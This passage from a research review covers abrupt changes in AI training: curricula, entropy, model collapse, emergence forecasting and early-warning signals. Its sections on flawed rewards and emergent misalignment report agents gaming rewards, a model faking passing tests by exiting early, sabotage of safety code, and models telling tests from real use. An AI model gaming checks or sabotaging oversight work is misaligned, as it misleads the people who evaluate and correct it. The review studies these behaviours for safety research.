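In another experiment, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70 per cent near step 200. It could then solve 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, but almost none that required a new kind of solution.

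### Gaps between easy and hard problems

Training on easier problems can help a model learn to solve harder ones. If a model gets each step of a calculation right 70 per cent of the time, it solves 17 per cent of five-step problems, 2.8 per cent of ten-step problems and 0.08 per cent of twenty-step problems. In a group of 16 attempts at one problem, the chances of getting both right and wrong answers are 95, 37 and 1.3 per cent respectively. If practice on the short problems raises the accuracy per step to 95 per cent, the model solves 36 per cent of the twenty-step problems, and nearly every group contains the mix of answers that makes it useful for training.

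Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, for a one-layer transformer that has to combine steps it can already perform. The model progresses smoothly if the problems at each level of difficulty are only moderately longer than those at the last, but if they are much longer, the reward stays flat for a long time and then jumps. Language models that they trained to multiply numbers also progressed steadily with a full range of lengths, but when the training included only a few widely spaced lengths, the longer multiplications improved after a delay or not at all.

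The same model and training method can therefore learn gradually or abruptly, depending on which problems the developers include.

### Falling entropy

As training favours successful answers, the model usually becomes more certain of each token. Researchers measure this with entropy, here applied to the next-token probabilities rather than to attention weights. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, followed the entropy of 11 models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training run, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain. The researchers fitted the relationship between performance R and entropy H with

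R = −a e^H + b,

where a and b are constants. Since entropy cannot fall below zero, R cannot exceed b − a. The fall feeds on itself, because a more certain model tries fewer alternatives and so has fewer chances to find a better one.

In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary for users of a training library, Cui and colleagues explain that entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that are already probable, and rises when training rewards a rare token. They restricted the updates that lowered entropy most. One version of this method raised the average score of a 32-billion-weight model on seven mathematics tests from 45.8 to 52.2. A 7-billion-weight model gained only 2 points.

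Entropy can fall because of clipping as well as the reward. GRPO and similar methods use clipping to limit how far one update can change a token's probability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping the updates that favour a token lowers entropy, while clipping those that discourage a token raises it. Developers can therefore adjust the clipping limits to counteract the decline.

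Later results contradict the idea that entropy sets a general limit on performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights using six methods, with one seed each. The methods with the highest entropy did not consistently score best. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models solved 61 and 71 per cent of problems in a standard mathematics test.

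Yu and colleagues also found higher entropy in failed answers than in successful ones, so part of the decline in entropy may come from the model making fewer mistakes. But they did find that the models used a somewhat narrower range of correct methods. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links falling entropy to another problem, since the models whose entropy fell most were also the worst at judging how likely they were to be right.

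Cheng and colleagues compared the methods a model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers.

A model that uses fewer methods can solve fewer problems when it gets many attempts. On most of the mathematics tests, training raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the share solved at least once from 34 to 51 per cent.

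In one run by Yu and colleagues, accuracy dropped from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. Over the same period, the share of answers with a final result in the required box fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent, as the model kept writing until it reached the length limit. It may have lost the ability to finish an answer rather than its knowledge of mathematics. Recovery was difficult because nearly every group now consisted entirely of failures. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, only 1.6 per cent of groups of eight would be mixed.

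### Performance against computation

Across many problems, reinforcement learning often improves a model quite smoothly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors (GPU-hours) to compare training methods. They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems and fitted it with

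R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the computation used, R₀ is the starting performance and A is the performance ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. When B is 2, reaching 90 per cent of the gain takes nine times as much computation as reaching 10 per cent.

In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance up to 100,000. The performance ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, calculating the final logits with 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. In three repeated runs with the final method, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

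This curve averages results over many problems, so, like a smooth training loss, it can hide sudden gains on individual problems. Khatri and colleagues also excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits because including them made the estimates less stable. The curve therefore describes progress after learning has started and does not predict how long a plateau like the one in DELTA will last.

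A partly completed run seldom shows where the ceiling lies. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) replaces the sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of computation, which is a good approximation before saturation. Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and found them almost indistinguishable. When they extended the runs to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. They also show that their growth law approximates either curve over a limited range, so a good fit is weak evidence about the underlying process.

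### Exploits of a flawed reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, including tricks that its designers did not intend. Suppose an honest method earns the reward 60 per cent of the time and an exploit earns it every time. If p is the share of attempts that use the exploit, the growth law becomes

dp/dt = 0.4 p²(1 − p)².

The exploit takes about 2,500 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 10 per cent, then only 66 more to reach 90 per cent. At 10 per cent, the average reward has risen only from 0.60 to 0.64, so a developer watching the reward would see little sign of the coming change.

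Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) observed abrupt shifts of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic control and a video game. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic, while those with larger networks stopped on the slip road, which kept the more numerous motorway cars moving fast but left the agent's car stuck. The reward rose with network size, while performance on the intended goal dropped sharply. This drop appeared across separately trained networks of different sizes, not within a single training run.

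### Misbehaviour that spreads

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*, where "emergent" means unexpectedly broad, not absent in smaller models. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of open questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Similar training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The study mainly compared models before and after training, so it did not establish that the change was abrupt.

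In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a jump during training. They trained models on bad medical advice and similar data, and produced emergent misalignment in one with only half a billion weights. They also produced it by training a very small add-on that can write only one direction into the residual stream. This direction turned sharply within a short stretch of training. When they amplified the add-on's effect, the share of misaligned answers jumped in the same stretch.

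*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) measured the change in the model's answers more directly, by comparing their distribution at successive points in training. It confirmed a rapid transition, but the transition came after the gradient's size peaked. Changes in alignment accounted for only part of the shift, since other features, such as the length of the answers, changed too.

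These three studies trained models on prepared examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. One method was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to pass.

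When the model learned to cheat, its scores on all the researchers' measures of misalignment rose sharply, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the spread to other kinds of misbehaviour, even though it still cheated. This resembles the result with the security class, and suggests that the broader change depends on both the behaviour and how the model interprets it.

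The sharp rise in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment came during training, as in the work of Turner and colleagues and of Arnold and Lörch. But MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught their model the tricks beforehand, so the timing is weak evidence of when an ordinary model would discover them.

### Repeated training on generated text

Unlike training with a reward, training on unselected output brings in no information from outside the model at each round, so random errors accumulate. In the simplest case, the model is a Gaussian distribution. Each round draws n samples from the current Gaussian and fits a new one to their mean and variance. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the distribution they came from, so each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, the expected variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value after 100 rounds.

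The variance in a typical run falls further, to about 13 per cent, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36 per cent. Larger samples slow the decline. With a million samples per round and division by n, the expected variance takes nearly 700,000 rounds to halve.

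The expected variance shrinks by the same proportion every round, so the decline involves no threshold. But rare items can disappear in a single round. A word that makes up one in 10,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 words. If the next model learns only from that sample and gives the word a probability of zero, the word cannot return.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same kind, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations. Each generation tended to perform worse on the original articles. By the ninth, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits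 with differently coloured tails. When they kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

The experiment replaced most or all of the old data in every round, whereas text on the internet usually stays there as new text appears. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data with adding to it. In linear regression, the test error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when each dataset replaced the last. When the data accumulated, the error never exceeded about 1.64 (π²/6) times its value after the first round. In experiments with language models, images and molecules, the models also collapsed when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated.

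The Gaussian example shows why. If every round adds n samples and the next fit uses all the samples so far, round t multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nt²) instead of 1 − 1/n. The losses shrink fast enough that their total stays bounded, however many rounds are run. With n = 100, the expected variance never falls below 98 per cent of its original value, even though the original samples make up only 1 per cent of the data after 100 rounds.

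### The share of real data

If the dataset stays the same size, some real data has to enter in each round. In the Gaussian example with 100 samples per round, the variance settles at 66 per cent of its original value if one of them is a fresh real sample, and at 95 per cent if ten are. The result depends mainly on the number of fresh real samples rather than their share. With r of them per round in a much larger sample, the variance settles at about 2r/(2r + 1) of its original value. Variety is lost gradually as r falls, with no critical share at which collapse begins.

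*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for more general models, repeated training stays stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. This is a sufficient condition, so a smaller share of real data does not necessarily lead to collapse.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is more pessimistic. It finds that a regression model can stop improving as its dataset grows, even if only 1 per cent of the data is synthetic, as long as that share stays constant. The synthetic examples contain a systematic error that does not average out as more are added. This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stay bounded over many rounds of training and still be larger than with real data alone.

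The share of real data developers need therefore depends on whether they want to prevent steady deterioration or to match a model trained entirely on real data. It also depends on how they select the generated text. These theories mostly assume that nobody checks that text, but developers can discard wrong answers or run generated code before they train on it. Such checks add outside information, as a reward does, but they can narrow the range of answers if only a few methods pass.

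## Warning signs and forecasts of abrupt change

Most explanations of abrupt changes come after the event, but a developer in the middle of a training run needs a forecast. A forecast can predict whether a change will come, when it will come, or how large it will be. A signal that precedes every jump may also appear in runs that never jump, and a developer who knows exactly when a jump will occur still can't tell from the timing what the score will be afterwards.

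The false-alarm rate matters most when the change is rare. Suppose one training run in 20 gains a dangerous ability, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of these cases. If the alarm also goes off in 10 per cent of the other runs, only about a third of alarms are correct, compared with 83 per cent if it goes off in 1 per cent of the other runs.

### Signals inside the network

A progress measure is a number, computed from a network's internals, that changes continuously while a mechanism forms. Nanda and colleagues used two for modular addition, but could design them only after working out the finished circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all other evidence for internal early warnings is also retrospective. Xu, for example, found that a measure of the variety in a head's output was raised at or before the point when each sampled induction head formed, but calculated it afterwards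 from saved versions of each model.

Other measures do not require knowing the circuit. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network's internal representations vary across d directions:

H = −(1/ln d) Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of the variance along direction k. H is 1 if the variance is equal along all directions and 0 if it all lies along one. In ten runs on modular arithmetic, H fell below 0.609 before the network generalised, by an average of 1,020 steps. When the researchers prevented the fall by mixing representations, the network generalised about 5,000 steps later.

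A formula for the remaining time, fitted to such runs, gave a longer but much less precise warning, averaging 12,370 steps with an uncertainty of 6,000 steps either way. It explained about 54 per cent of the variation. H also fell in simpler networks without attention that never generalised, so relying on the fall alone would cause false alarms.

### Induction forecast run by run

The best test of forecasts made in advance concerns the induction circuit, whose first part is a head that attends to the previous token. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs crossed it in almost exactly the order in which they developed induction. The best training-loss threshold ranked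 the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps.

Howe then predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and posted this rule in a public code repository before training new networks. The forecast was right in all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive data, and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The simple alarm did not go off in these runs, except in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. There it went off in all ten runs without repetition. In that language, a stricter alarm that also required an early improvement in copying gave no false alarms and a median lead of 1,900 steps. With the right alarm for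 each language, there were no false alarms in 33 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

The assumption of a fixed delay also failed when the learning rate changed. Halving the rate made the gap between alarm and induction 2.3 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84 per cent of the way to induction. A new rule therefore predicted induction at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 would mean induction between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The new rule was right in all five runs at a previously untested learning rate, but five successes are too few to show that it is reliable.

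These experiments covered one ability with a known precursor, in very small models. Measures like H may also be unreliable. In Howe's grokking experiments, a spectral measure that needed no labelled data first gave 34,200 steps of warning, but then failed a test planned in advance because it raised false alarms in new runs.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights produce the same outputs. Its local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a solution is, meaning how freely the weights can move without raising the loss. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than t above the loss at the solution. The LLC is

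λ = −lim log₂[V(t/2)/V(t)] as t approaches 0,

so halving the tolerance t divides the volume by about 2^λ. For an ordinary bowl with d weights, λ is d/2. The two-weight loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has a valley along which the weights can move freely, so its λ is ½ instead of 1.

In a large network, researchers estimate the LLC by letting the weights wander randomly near their current values and measuring how much the loss rises on average. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) reports such estimates for each attention head of a two-layer language model without feed-forward components. The heads' coefficients were similar at first and diverged during training. Heads with the same function followed similar curves, and in the second layer, heads that memorised many common phrases ended with higher values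 than induction heads.

The method for estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the estimates more than their exact values. Barez and colleagues report that changes in the LLC coincide with known stages of training, but that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

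The same theory suggests another signal, the influence of one training example on the loss of another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, model a transition as a shift of probability from an old solution to a new one. If the new solution has probability π, the shift adds a term proportional to π(1 − π) to the influence. They confirmed in a small network that influence peaks at transitions and can change sign, and found that it changes suddenly at known stages in language models. The signal comes late for a warning, because the added term is only 4 per cent of its maximum at π = 0.01 and 36 per cent at π = 0.1, and it peaks when the transition is half complete.

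### Success rates far below 1 per cent

Testing a model many times can reveal an ability before it shows up in ordinary scores. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success requires about 300 attempts if the success rate is 1 per cent, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01 per cent. Estimating the rate to within about a third requires roughly ten successes, which takes about three times as many attempts.

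The GPT-3 scores on three-digit addition show how much a forecast can depend on measuring low scores precisely. If −ln(score) falls as a power of model size, the scores of 1 per cent at 6 billion weights and 8 per cent at 13 billion give a forecast of 72 per cent at 175 billion, where the actual score was 80 per cent. But the forecast would have been 81 per cent if the smaller model's true score had been 0.5 per cent, and 56 per cent if it had been 2 per cent. The forecast was also reconstructed afterwards, with a formula already known to fit.

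A forecast of timing depends even more on the assumed growth law. If a success rate has just doubled from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent and follows the logistic equation, it will reach 50 per cent after about 12 more periods as long as that doubling. If it follows dp/dt = p²(1 − p)², the law for a rewarded action in reinforcement learning, it will reach 50 per cent after about one. Two measurements fit both laws, however accurate they are, but a third would distinguish them, because the second doubling takes as long as the first under the logistic equation and half as long under the reinforcement learning law.

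Researchers can also use a small sample of queries to forecast rare failures in use. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues (2025), who measured how likely a model was to give a harmful response to each query in such a sample. The highest probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could forecast them for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. The method predicts how often a fixed model will fail, rather than what its successor will be able to do.

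### Fine-tuning smaller models

When a model does no better than chance, there may be no successes to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way around this. Fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples shift the threshold further. They describe the pretraining loss at which performance starts to rise as

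E(D) = k (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Researchers fitted the formula to saved versions of a model with 3 billion weights and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tasks. They then left out the more advanced versions of the small model to see how early the formula could still predict the threshold.

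| Task | Lead in training computation |
|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

If a developer's training computation grew fivefold every year, a fourfold lead would give about ten months' warning and a twofold lead about five. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because the larger models already existed and Snell and colleagues compared versions of their formula on the same four tasks. They also made one forecast that they could not check, for a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16 per cent of these problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve them would start to appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range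 of 250 to 500 billion.

The method forecasts when improvement starts but not how far it goes. For abilities that have already started to improve, Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecasts across a 1,000-fold increase in computation. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* models the shape of the rise with sigmoid curves fitted to 12 abilities, and reports that these curves predict data outside the fit four times as accurately as power laws. But before the rise begins, many sigmoids with different thresholds and slopes fit the flat data almost equally well.

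### Slow recovery and growing fluctuations

Ecologists and other scientists look for warning signs that do not depend on the details of a system. As a bowl becomes flatter, a marble in it rolls back to the centre more slowly, and random knocks move it further. *Learning from the past* (2024) explains that the same happens near many bifurcations, an effect called critical slowing down. A simple model is

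x_(t+1) = φ x_t + noise,

where x is the distance from a resting point. The resting point is stable when φ is between −1 and 1. The table assumes noise with a variance of 1.

| φ | Steps to halve a disturbance | Variance of x | Correlation between successive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 | 0.99 |
| −0.99 | 69 | 50 | −0.99 |

These signs should appear when conditions change slowly and a resting point gradually loses its stability. Examples are the threshold at r = 0 in the logistic equation and the merging of two resting points in recurrent networks. But in a valley that is becoming too steep for the learning rate, φ approaches −1. The fluctuations grow, but successive values alternate, so an alarm triggered by rising correlation would miss the danger. Large networks can also train at this edge of stability for long periods, so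 an alarm that detected it would stay on without any failure.

A logistic rise over time should not show critical slowing down, because it starts from an unstable equilibrium and no equilibrium is losing stability. Chance escapes, such as a model leaving a repetition loop after sampling an unlikely token, need not show it either. A first-order transition should show it only if the system stays in the old state until that state disappears.

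In the attention heads that Lavie and colleagues analysed, fluctuations grow before the continuous transition with linear attention, but not before the first-order jump with softmax attention. Researchers can still forecast that jump, because the theory gives the critical amount of data in advance.

Farid lists as an open question whether variance and autocorrelation rise before grokking, the formation of induction heads and loss spikes. He proposes checking the loss and the size of the gradient in runs where the time of the transition is known. Most related work does not test forecasts, but Howe reports that Notsawo and colleagues used early oscillations in a network's loss to predict whether it would grok. Hennick and Corlouer found spectral precursors in four settings, but did not report lead times or false-alarm rates.

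*Network resilience* (2020) notes that slow recovery does not always precede a transition in noisy biological systems, which suggests caution in using it as a warning sign for AI models. A signal can also identify failures reliably but too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) trained classifiers on language models' internal states to predict repetition loops. The classifiers gave a warning before more than half of the loops in Apertus and Llama models. They detected 99 per cent of the loops in a Mistral model, but mostly after the loops had started.

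### Smooth averages and sudden skills

An average over many skills is easier to forecast than any single skill. Suppose that each of 100 skills appears at a random point in a series of 20 model releases. The average score then rises by about 5 points per release, give or take 2, and a straight line predicts it well. But halfway through the series, each skill still missing has only a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the next release, and the line does not show which ones will appear.

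The steady growth of METR's time horizons helps forecast the typical length of task that future models can complete, but not whether the next model will be able to carry out a particular cyberattack. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, a method for finding changes that such averages hide. It groups training examples whose losses fall in similar ways, and it has found concepts that a model learned abruptly even though the total loss showed no sudden change.

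### Forecasts and safety decisions

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt ineffective measures if they act too early but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. They also warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A forecast based on test scores would then rely on misleading data.

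Researchers disagree about how much warning is possible. Lavie and colleagues argue that first-order transitions set fundamental limits on monitoring, and that a model could move into a higher risk class before anyone is prepared. Howe argues that researchers can forecast when a specific ability will emerge if they know its precursor. Both can be right, because only Howe followed individual training runs. For most dangerous abilities, nobody yet knows the precursor.

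Some forecasts may be useful even if they don't predict when a change will happen. Barez and colleagues cite a model that used measurements taken during training to predict later reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in its reward. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it would assign the first a higher risk 82 per cent of the time. They also propose that developers agree in advance on an acceptable range for such a measurement, intervene when the measurement leaves that range, and then test whether the intervention worked. No published system does all of this at scale.

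Developers of the largest models usually have only one run of each kind, so they cannot measure how often an alarm would be wrong. Howe suggests training comparison models that cannot gain the ability, for example by removing the data they would need to learn it. Training should still favour the precursor in some of these models, because the simple alarm failed every time in that case.
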